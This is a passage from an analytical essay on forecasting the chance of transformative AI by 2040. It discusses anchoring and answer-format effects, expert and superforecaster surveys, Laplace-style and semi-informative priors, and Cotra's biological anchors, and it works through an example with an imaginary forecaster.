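| By 2040; 2041–60; 2061–80; 2081–2100; later or never | 20% | 3.8% |
| By 2040; 2041–2100; later or never | 33% | 5.1% |
| By 2040; later or never | 50% | 6.8% |
| By 2030; 2031–35; 2036–40; later or never | 75% | 9.3% |

The same evidence can produce estimates from about 4% to 9%. If the evidence pointed to 50%, the estimates would vary much less in proportion, from 47% to 52.5%. Anyone who lists the early years one by one because they care mainly about the near future should expect to collect higher estimates for those years.

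### When 50% means "no idea"

When surveys asked people about the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, suspiciously many answered exactly 50%. In two studies, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999, *Fifty-fifty=50%?*) found that this excess appeared when people could write in any number and vanished when they were given a scale with explicit options. Apparently some people had written 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", in the sense of having no idea.

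When some people answer 50% because they have no idea, the average can be a number that nobody believes. If 90 people out of 100 say 0% and the other ten say 50%, the average is 5%. The median is 0%, which is one reason to prefer medians when summarising such answers.

An individual forecaster can make the same mistake. One way to reach 5% was to multiply a 10% chance that transformative AI is feasible by a 50% chance that it arrives by 2040 if it is. If the forecaster chose 50% only because they had no idea, they might as easily have chosen 20% or 80%, and the final figure would have been 2% or 8%.

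A simple precaution is to ask people whether a probability they give is a good estimate or whether they don't know the chances. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked this of 1,020 people who judged their chances of living or dying in the next ten years. Forecasters could label their own probabilities in the same way.

### Very small probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasts of long-run risks, found a far larger effect when it surveyed the public about human extinction. It asked 912 college graduates for the probability of extinction by 2100. Their median answers were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI.

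In a follow-up survey, the Institute asked respondents from the same sample to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". It also showed them ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million (750,000 times lower), and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million (600,000 times lower).

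A reader commenting on the Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* called this very strong evidence of anchoring, and thought the anchoring worked in both directions. The list of rare events may have pulled answers down, but asking for a percentage also suggests an answer between 1 and 99.

The follow-up changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which change mattered more. Another commenter proposed a way to separate their effects. One group would see the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another would see more common events in the 1-in-X format, such as a die landing on five.

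Neither of the Institute's medians for the chance of extinction from AI, 2% and 1 in 30 million, deserves much trust. The first is about as likely as getting five or six heads in a row, and the second is a third of the chance that a given baby becomes president. Many respondents probably had no belief precise enough to choose between these numbers, so they made up an answer from whatever the question supplied. Even surveys that report percentages can differ widely. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans about extinction from AI by 2100 and found a median near 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%.

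People who have thought about AI for years may be harder to sway. An employee of the Institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect in its tournament, among both the experts and the superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests). Most of the experts already had considered views, and the superforecasters were more fluent in probability. The first reader agreed, but replied that a nearly millionfold effect could be much smaller in these groups and still matter. For example, if a change of format lowered an expert's 5% tenfold, it would become 0.5%.

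Changing the answer format is unlikely to move someone with a detailed argument for 5% by 2040 to one in several million. But a person who uses 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't laugh at it" might well have written "1 in 1,000" if the format had encouraged such small numbers. The forum contributor who cut an upper limit on the probability of AGI from 0.1% to 0.02% after looking up one election similarly relied on a comparison.

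Slovic and colleagues found that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, but this doesn't establish that small figures are usually too high. Ordinary error could produce part of this pattern, because an estimate of a small probability can be much too high but only slightly too low. Suppose everyone's real belief is 1%, but half their answers miss by three points upward and half by three points downward. Half will say 4%, and the other half will say 0%, because they can't say −2%. The average answer is 2%, double the real belief.

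In the same experiments, people overestimated the frequency of some causes of death and underestimated that of others, perhaps because events like homicide are easy to remember. It isn't obvious whether this would make forecasts of powerful AI too high or too low, because films and news reports make it easy to imagine, but nobody can remember it arriving before.

Small probabilities are also easy to misread. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that "5%", "1 in 20" and "5 in every 100" mean the same thing but can affect people differently. It suggests using frequencies for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals. It also warns against comparing "1 in 500" with "1 in 700", because some readers take the bigger number for the bigger risk. Using the same denominator throughout avoids this. For example, chances of 0.02%, 1% and 5% become 2, 100 and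 500 in 10,000.

### What rounding throws away

Vague words can do damage too, so "unlikely" isn't necessarily a more honest answer than "5%", even if answers are this easy to shift. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report thought people would read this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable.

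In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), which recounts this episode, Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are expressed in vague language. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a broad category, as if the forecaster had used a phrase instead of a number, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. Two categories correspond to verbs like "we judge", three to low, medium and high confidence, and seven to a scale of phrases such as "very unlikely".

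| Categories | All forecasters, mean loss | All forecasters, median loss | Superforecasters, mean loss | Superforecasters, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40% | 10% |
| 3 | 12% | 7% | 236% | 55% |
| 2 | 31% | 22% | 562% | 142% |

The superforecasters, who were the top 2% each year, lost by far the most in percentage terms, partly because their original scores were so good that even a modest absolute loss was proportionally large. Still, the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability. Once forecasting skill was taken into account, training and teamwork predicted who benefited from precision, but education and numeracy hardly did.

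For a figure like 5%, the most relevant results are those for the lowest of the seven categories, 0% to 14%, where rounding turns 1%, 5% and 10% all into about 7%. Rounding made superforecasters' Brier scores in this range 32% worse at the median. For forecasters as a whole, it improved the median score by 0.5% but made the mean 3.4% worse. When the US Holocaust Memorial Museum discussed the study, Friedman told the museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. That fits the superforecasters' results much better than the results for forecasters as a whole.

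Even the superforecasters' result may be weak evidence about the difference between 5% and 10%. If the stated probabilities are perfectly calibrated, rounding 1% up to 7% makes the expected Brier score about 38% worse, but rounding 5% up or 10% down to 7% makes it only about 1% worse. The large losses could therefore come mainly from forecasts very close to zero. On the logarithmic score too, superforecasters lost accuracy from rounding in this range at the median, while forecasters as a whole gained.

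It is also unclear whether these findings apply to events decades away. The average forecast in the study came 76 days before its question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say that their data cannot describe forecasts several years ahead. They found similar results for the shorter and longer questions in their data. But those questions had precise rules for deciding the outcome, and there were enough of them to identify the forecasters whose small differences in probability were informative. Transformative AI by 2040 is an ill-defined event, and people forecasting it have no record of similar forecasts.

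Such records take a very long time to build. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues began the research for *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* in 1988, extended it in 1997, and wrote up the results only in 2022 and 2023. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Success on short-range questions also cannot settle whom to trust on long-range ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

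This is a good reason to doubt that 5% is a better estimate than 6%, but not to report only "somewhere under 14%". Someone who hesitates between 5% and 10% but leans towards 5% can record that leaning by reporting 6% or 7%, and a reader who doesn't trust the extra precision can round the number.

### Working out a number for AI by 2040

The best-known aid for helping a person turn a feeling into a figure is the equivalent bet. The forecaster imagines a wheel with a coloured sector covering 5% of it and compares two tickets. One wins if the event happens, and the other wins if the wheel stops in the sector. The forecaster enlarges the sector if they prefer the ticket on the event and shrinks it if they prefer the ticket on the wheel. When they can't choose between the tickets, the sector's share of the wheel is their probability. As with the urn of twenty balls, they should compare only the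 chances and ignore the prize.

General training in forecasting also helps. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores on short-range political questions by 6 to 11%. For a single event in 2040, the aids can show whether a person's answers are consistent with each other, but not whether they are accurate.

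An imaginary forecaster, Dana, feels at the end of 2026 that transformative AI by 2040 has "about a 5% chance". To weaken the anchor, she sets that number aside and starts with a wheel sector of 0.1%, which she gradually widens. She finds transformative AI by 2040 clearly more likely than the wheel landing on the sector until the sector reaches 3%. She then starts again at 50% and shrinks the sector, and finds the wheel landing on it clearly more likely until it reaches 12%. Between 3% and 12%, she can't tell which is more likely. She settles on 6%, which is twice the lower limit and half the upper one.

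Next she compares this with chances she can calculate. Four heads in a row has a probability of 6.25%, and ten in a row about 0.1%. Transformative AI by 2040 seems to her about as likely as four heads and far more likely than ten, so she probably wouldn't have answered one in a million even if the question had used the 1-in-X format.

She then asks herself about other dates, both by choosing a year and estimating the probability and by choosing a probability and estimating the year. AI researchers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gave different answers depending on which of these logically equivalent questions they were asked, so it's worth trying both. Dana gives 15% when asked about 2060, but when asked for years, she gives 2045 for 10% and 2090 for 50%. The table shows the hazard rates her answers imply.

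| Period | Chance by end of period, first answers | Implied yearly rate | Chance by end of period, revised | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2040 | 6% | 0.44% | 6% | 0.44% |
| 2041–2045 | 10% | 0.87% | 10% | 0.87% |
| 2046–2060 | 15% | 0.38% | 25% | 1.2% |
| 2061–2090 | 50% | 1.8% | 50% | 1.3% |

Dana's first answers imply that the yearly chance doubles after 2040, falls by more than half after 2045, and then more than quadruples after 2060. She has no reason to expect this pattern. She believes that research builds on itself, so she raises her figure for 2060 to 25%, which makes the yearly chance rise steadily. She could instead have moved the 10% date later, but then she might have had to lower her figure for 2040 too.

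Finally, she unpacks both sides of the question, because listing only the ways transformative AI could arrive would raise her estimate. She asks which of Karnofsky's three routes would come first, so that they don't overlap, and gives 4% to AI doing the work of scientists, 3% to AI doing most jobs and 2% to a technology such as autonomous weapons. She then lists reasons transformative AI might not have arrived by the end of 2040, giving 35% to research stalling, 40% to AI improving but still falling short, 20% to AI being capable enough but people being slow to use it, and 15% to governments or a disaster stopping the work.

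She gives arrival 9% and non-arrival 110%, for a total of 119%, much as support theory predicts. Scaling the total down to 100% leaves 7.6% for arrival. She suspects this is a little high, because three of her seven categories involve arrival, and an equal split across the categories would have given it 43%. She keeps 6% as her best estimate and writes it as "about 6 in 100", noting that anything from 3 to 12 felt defensible.

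## What surveys of experts show

Dana worked out one number with some care, but most published expert estimates come from surveys, in which busy researchers may give a dozen or more forecasts in one sitting. Averaging their answers removes some of the individual error, but not errors that most people make in the same direction, such as those caused by a question's wording. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the implied chance of human-level AI by 2040 is about 46% with one wording and 14% with another.

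### From many answers to one curve

Respondents to these surveys usually give a few points on a timeline. In a fixed-probability question, they give the years that correspond to set probabilities, typically 10%, 50% and 90%. In a fixed-year question, they give probabilities for set dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years from now.

Grace and colleagues used each format for a random half of their respondents and fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers. They then averaged the probabilities from all the curves for each year. Suppose five researchers give chances of 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% and 95% by 2040. The average is 36%, although the median is 20% and two of the five said 5% or less.

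The real answers also varied widely. A bigger sample makes the average more precise, but it doesn't show that researchers agree. Adamczewski reanalysed the same data and preferred to plot the median answer with the range covering the middle half of respondents. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* used his reanalysis to argue that researchers expect advanced AI later than the usual headlines suggest. Its writer offered to bet against people whose timelines were much shorter than the median expert's.

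The question format also affects the answers. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance within 17 years, by 2040. Those who were given years and asked for probabilities reached 50% only after 34 years, in 2057. If the yearly chance is constant, the second group's answer implies about a 29% chance by 2040. The published 50% date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers.

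### Early polls and their guest lists

In 2006, the organisers of a conference marking fifty years of AI research asked participants when, at the earliest, machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said it was more than 50 years away and another 41% said it would never happen. Three years later, 21 participants at a conference on AGI gave even odds of AI doing Nobel-level research by 2045. The two surveys put different questions to different groups, and people who attend a conference on AGI presumably consider it achievable.

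Müller and Bostrom, who recount both polls in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, ran their own poll in 2012 and 2013. They approached about 550 people in four groups and received 170 responses. Their definition of HLMI required only that it match a typical person in most professions. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

The median respondent in this old poll gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. The average year given for a 50% chance was later, 2081, because some respondents gave very late dates, and the form accepted any year up to 5000. Both figures leave out respondents who ticked "never", who made up 4% on the 50% question and 16.5% on the 90% question.

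The choice of groups also affected the result. Participants in two AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 responses, and their median date for a 50% chance was 2040. The median was 2048 among participants in a philosophy and theory of AI conference, and 2050 among both highly cited AI authors and members of the Greek AI association. The AGI participants also had the highest response rate, at 65%, compared with 29% for the highly cited authors and 10% for the Greek association. If Müller and Bostrom had invited fewer people from the AGI conferences, their headline date would probably have been several years later.

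### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, avoids this problem by inviting people who have published in leading AI journals and conferences, whatever they think of AGI. It has run the survey four times. It released the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, more than 18 months after collecting the answers in December 2024.

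In each survey, some researchers estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), and others when machines could do the same for every occupation (full automation of labor). The published summaries mostly give the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50%. A rough way to convert this to a chance by 2040 is to assume that the yearly chance is constant. If the 50% date is *m* years after the survey and 2040 is *t* years after it, the chance by 2040 is

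1 − 0.5^(*t*/*m*).

For HLMI in the 2023 survey, *m* is 24 and *t* is 17, which gives a 39% chance by 2040. The assumption is crude for an individual's forecast, but it fits the combined forecasts well. It gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037, and both dates match the survey.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% date, every task | Implied chance by 2040 | 50% date, every occupation | Implied chance by 2040 |
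|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 31% | 2136 | 13% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 28% | 2164 | 8% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 39% | 2116 | 12% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 46% | 2098 | 14% |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2023 survey drew on six venues instead of two, but researchers from the new venues had similar opinions to the rest, so the wider sample doesn't explain the change. Between 2016 and 2024, the implied yearly chance of HLMI rose from about 1.5% to 3.8%, which is about ten times the constant yearly rate now implied by a 5% chance by 2040.

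Estimates for particular abilities moved differently. Of the 18 narrower tasks that Grace and colleagues asked about in 2016, researchers in the later surveys expected 15 to take longer than the 2016 respondents had. Probably few respondents worked out their date for HLMI by adding up the abilities AI still lacked. They may have relied on a general impression of how fast the field was moving, and ChatGPT may have changed that impression.

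### Every task or every occupation

In 2023 the combined forecast put full automation of occupations 69 years later than HLMI, and the gap in the 2024 survey was still 56 years. This is surprising because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation, or be very close to it. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large.

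Both questions ask respondents to consider what machines could do, regardless of whether anyone would adopt them, and to leave aside jobs or tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. So slow adoption and a preference for human workers shouldn't explain the gap, though some respondents may have ignored the instructions.

The surrounding questions may have affected the answers. Before estimating the date of full automation, people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may give a much later date than someone asked about "every task", which is easy to read as "most things people do". Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without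 major disruption, but this difference could explain a gap of 69 years only if people thought such a disruption very likely.

Grace and colleagues tried a third method in 2023. They asked respondents what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they began working in it, and extrapolated from the answers. The median projection was 19 years to human level, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This gives some reason to prefer the earlier date, although the projection depends on the remaining progress being no harder than the progress already made.

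Most respondents saw only one of the two questions, so most weren't contradicting themselves. But a group with a settled view of when AI will match people should give similar dates for two nearly equivalent descriptions. The dates differed by 69 years, and the probabilities by 2040 were 39% and 12%, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view and formed one while reading the question.

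Superforecasters' estimates also vary with the wording of the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which included 80 of them, they gave advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that, with different wording, they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. If the chance per year is constant, those answers imply about 28% and 5% by 2040, a gap that four months of deliberation evidently didn't prevent.

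Answers to some questions change less when the wording changes. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023, four versions of a question about human extinction or a similarly bad outcome produced medians of 5%, 5%, 5% and 10%. But all four asked for percentages, so they don't show whether experts would have given far smaller numbers in a 1-in-X format, as the public did.

### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the institute's *Experts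 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* instead describes the threshold as outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, which sounds harder.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

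Multiplying 80% by 50% gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The same method gives 20% by 2039 and, with a straight line between the 2039 and 2050 points, about 22% by 2040. These figures are approximate, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 30%, 80% and 90%, and the chance of it arriving by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 90%, 20% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' own overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 27%, 16% and 45%, with a median of 27%.

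The multiplication would be exact if the panellists who thought AGI more likely also expected it sooner, because the same panellist would then give the median answer to both questions. That is plausible, but the published medians don't show whether it is true.

Another question in the same survey comes closer to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. Panellists forecast how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, or 35% in total. Superforecasters gave 31.5% to the two levels together.

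Experts therefore seem to think that AI on the scale of agriculture is more likely by 2040 than AGI. This could be consistent, since AI might transform the world while falling short of the best professionals in some jobs. But the 35% is an average, which a few very high answers can raise, while the 22% comes from medians. People also tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they see, and two of the levels on the scale count as transformative. Of the experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026, 53% thought level 8 was the most likely outcome.

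The median forecast leaves out both how unsure each expert was and how much the experts disagreed. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed the panel's first round of forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* and found that about half of the total variation came from each person's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between people.

### A vote share reported as a probability

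In its first round, the panel also considered three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The experts' average prediction for rapid progress was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented this as a 23% chance of a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer.

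Critics objected that a scenario can be the best match without coming true. Panellists could not answer "none of these", so a world with almost no progress would still have counted as slow progress, even though the slow scenario was ambitious. Among other things, it described AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.

They also objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who feels sure that 23% of the panel will choose rapid progress should answer 23%, even if they think there is almost no chance that it will be the most popular choice. The two numbers are equal only in special cases. For example, if a panellist sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone votes for the rapid scenario, and expects nobody to vote for it otherwise, the vote share they expect is also 23%.

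One of the report's authors accepted the point about the best match and promised to correct the wording. But he defended presenting the answers as probabilities, arguing that letting the panel judge the outcome made it possible to reward accurate forecasts of a broad scenario. He added that other questions in the survey better covered the full range of possible futures. The Institute later changed the report and the announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

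The original sentence had to be corrected because the answers couldn't support its dramatic claim. The AGI question doesn't have the same flaw, because panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI had arrived. Their answers are still forecasts of what experts will say, and AGI might change the economy long before experts agree that it has arrived.

### Forecasting sites and quick polls

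On Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, the median date for AGI is much earlier. According to Grace and colleagues, it moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. In late July 2026, the site's median was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Both questions require one system to pass a set of specified tests, and the second set is harder and includes robotics. The expected wait has shrunk from 50 years to five even for thresholds that include robotics, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models under human direction.

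A median of 2032 implies that the chance of AGI by 2040 is well above 50%. But a system could pass every test on the list without causing anything like an industrial revolution, so someone could accept the Metaculus date and still give transformative AI a much lower chance by 2040. Metaculus forecasters also choose which questions to answer, and those who expect AGI soon may find these questions more interesting.

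An online poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 produced even earlier dates. It asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press account, reports that 22.3% thought such AI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. Yet 52.4% said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. These four percentages total 118.4%, so at least 18% of respondents must have said that AGI needed a breakthrough and also that it already existed or would arrive within five years. Those who expect a breakthrough soon can consistently hold both views, but the overlap makes the poll a weak guide to how hard they think the problem is.

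### Where 5% by 2040 stands

The table lists the estimates that come closest to a probability of transformative AI by 2040. All except those for the impact of AI were converted from estimates for other dates.

| Group and date of forecast | Event | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Machines can do every task | 46% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | Impact at least comparable to agriculture | 35% |
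| Panel superforecasters, 2026 | Impact at least comparable to agriculture | 31.5% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | AGI, by agreement of the panel | 22% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 14% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AGI, lower of two wordings | 5% |

Five per cent is below every estimate from 2024 or later, and well below the panel experts' average of 35% for an impact on the scale Karnofsky meant. The only estimate that matches it is four years old and comes from a group that gave a much higher answer to a similar question. Someone who gives 5% today therefore disagrees with the typical expert, but probably not with every expert, because the answers vary so widely that many could be 5% or lower even with an average of 35%.

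People who answer surveys may expect AI sooner than those who don't. In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and about 10% replied. If the other 90% would have given HLMI an average chance of 5% by 2040, the average for everyone invited would fall from 46% to about 9%, though nothing suggests a difference that extreme. Grace and colleagues checked for this bias in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but this can't show what the people who didn't reply believe.

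Other selection effects probably make the estimates too low. The 2024 survey team thought their sample had too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it was drawn from. Murphy and colleagues note that the panel forecasts far less progress than the heads of those companies, who say superintelligence is imminent. Company staff have seen more of the newest systems, but they have money and reputations invested in rapid progress, so adding them would raise the average without necessarily making it more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that the panel's experts have also been too cautious on at least one coding benchmark.

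Off-the-cuff answers, such as 50% for "no idea", could also push an average up. If four-fifths of respondents really believed 5% and the rest wrote 50%, the average would be 14%, the same as the figure for every occupation, so such answers could explain the gap between 5% and the lowest recent estimate. For them to explain the highest, 46% for every task, more than nine in ten respondents would have to write 50% because they had no opinion, which is implausible.

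## What base rates and models add, and where judgement re-enters

Forecasters have tried to calculate the chance of transformative AI by 2040 rather than rely on intuition or surveys. They have started from the long record of failure to build AGI, the computing power of the brain, lists of necessary steps, and trends in what AI systems can do. Their answers range from under 1% to well over 50%. The calculations are useful mainly for showing which assumptions lead to which answers. Each result still depends largely on an input that somebody had to guess.

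### Seventy years of failure

People have been trying to build AGI since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI, and by most definitions they haven't succeeded. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for turning a record like this into a probability. His example was someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past *N* days. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance *p* of rising every day, and that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start. After *N* sunrises, the plausibility of each value is proportional to *p*^*N*, and the average of *p*, weighted by plausibility, is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

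For AGI, each year of research is a trial, and every trial so far has failed. After *m* failures, the chance that the next year also fails is (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2). The chance that all of the next *n* years fail is

(*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2) × (*m* + 2)/(*m* + 3) × … × (*m* + *n*)/(*m* + *n* + 1).

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (*m* + 1)/(*m* + *n* + 1). The chance of success within *n* years is therefore *n*/(1 + *m* + *n*). With 70 failed years up to the end of 2026 and 14 years left until the end of 2040, the chance is 14/85, or 16.5%.

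Tom Davidson worked through this calculation in his 2021 report for Coefficient Giving on semi-informative priors and concluded that its answer is too high. Laplace's rule, applied in 1956, would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary choice of one year as the length of a trial. It would be 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

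Davidson's solution was to keep Laplace's one imaginary success but allow more imaginary failures. The forecaster chooses *f*, the chance that the first year of research would have produced AGI. One success in 1/*f* imaginary trials leaves *b* = 1/*f* − 1 failures, and the chance of success within *n* years becomes

*n*/(*b* + *m* + *n*).

Laplace's rule is the special case where *f* is 1/2. At the start of research, AGI has an even chance of arriving within *b* years, which makes *f* easier to interpret.

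| First-year chance *f* | Years of research for an even chance, as seen from 1956 | Chance by end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 16.5% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 7.7% |
| 1/197 | 196 | 5.0% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 3.7% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 1.3% |

On this model, a person who gives a probability of 5% must think that someone in 1956 should have expected AGI to take about two centuries. The 70 years of failure do little to support that estimate, because with *f* at 1/300 they lower the chance of success in the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370.

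Davidson estimated *f* from the history of comparable projects. The table converts his estimates for four kinds of project into chances by 2040.

| Comparison | Suggested *f* | Chance by end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3000 to 1/50, conservatively 1/300 | 0.5% to 10.5%, conservatively 3.7% |
| Transformative technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 7.7% |
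| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 6.6% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 5.5% |

The second comparison guards against the problem Baumann raised, that giving many upheavals a sizeable probability implies that some are almost bound to happen. The conjectures have the best data and give a result close to 5%, but Davidson considered them the least informative of the four because he doubted that proving a theorem is much like developing AGI. He thought the first comparison the most relevant, but it rests on a list of 11 successful projects, with a median time to completion of 75 years, and leaves out projects that failed. He settled on a range for *f* of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess, and said that others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

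Counting years also ignores the growth of the field. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in total research effort or in computing power, a period of rapid growth contains more trials. Suppose the 14 years to 2040 contain as many trials as 42 years at the old pace. With *f* at 1/300, the chance by 2040 rises from 3.7% to 10.2%. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036, starting from 2020, was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted research effort and 15% when he counted computing power.

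He combined these versions by giving each a weight of 30% and leaving 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. The result was 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18% for other inputs he found plausible. He said he had set the weights "using intuition".

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the method, called the method useless because AI research had no clear first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson argues that the trials don't have to be real. They produce a probability distribution for the total effort AGI requires, and people can judge that distribution directly. Someone who finds a "first trial" meaningless can still ask whether 299 years was a sensible median in 1956, though they would have no good way to check their answer.

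### The computing power of the brain

Davidson deliberately ignored evidence about how close AI is to human ability. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had tried to measure the remaining distance in a 2020 report on "biological anchors", which uses the brain to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI system. The main version of her method has five steps:

1. Estimate how large a neural network would have to be to match the human brain.
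2. Estimate how many examples it would need to learn from, and how much work each example would involve.
3. Combine these to get the computing power required with the algorithms of 2020.
4. Forecast how quickly algorithms will improve, hardware will get cheaper and spending will grow.
5. Find the year when a developer could afford the training.

Other versions replace the first three steps with the computation a brain performs in a human lifetime, which gives an early date, or with all the computation involved in evolution, which gives a late one. Cotra had to decide how to weight the versions, and she gave most weight to those that use neural networks. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Linear interpolation between the first two points gives a chance of about 27% by 2040.

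The fourth step shows how much a single guess can matter. Measurements on one image-recognition task suggested that the computing power needed for a given result halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a halving time of 2.5 years, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative system that nobody has built. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" about the size of this adjustment. Over 20 years, the requirement falls by a factor of 256 if it halves every 2.5 years, and by a factor of about 33,000 if it halves every 16 months.

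In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI to 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050, mainly because she changed her mind about what a transformative system would have to do. She had pictured AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest of science. She also came to think such systems wouldn't need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, so training them could take less compute.

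Some new evidence pointed the other way. A 2022 study of how language models improve with size suggested that large models should be trained on more data than she had assumed, and companies had been slower than she expected to turn language models into useful products. She called her new numbers volatile and said that even in 2020 she would have given meaningfully different ones on different days.

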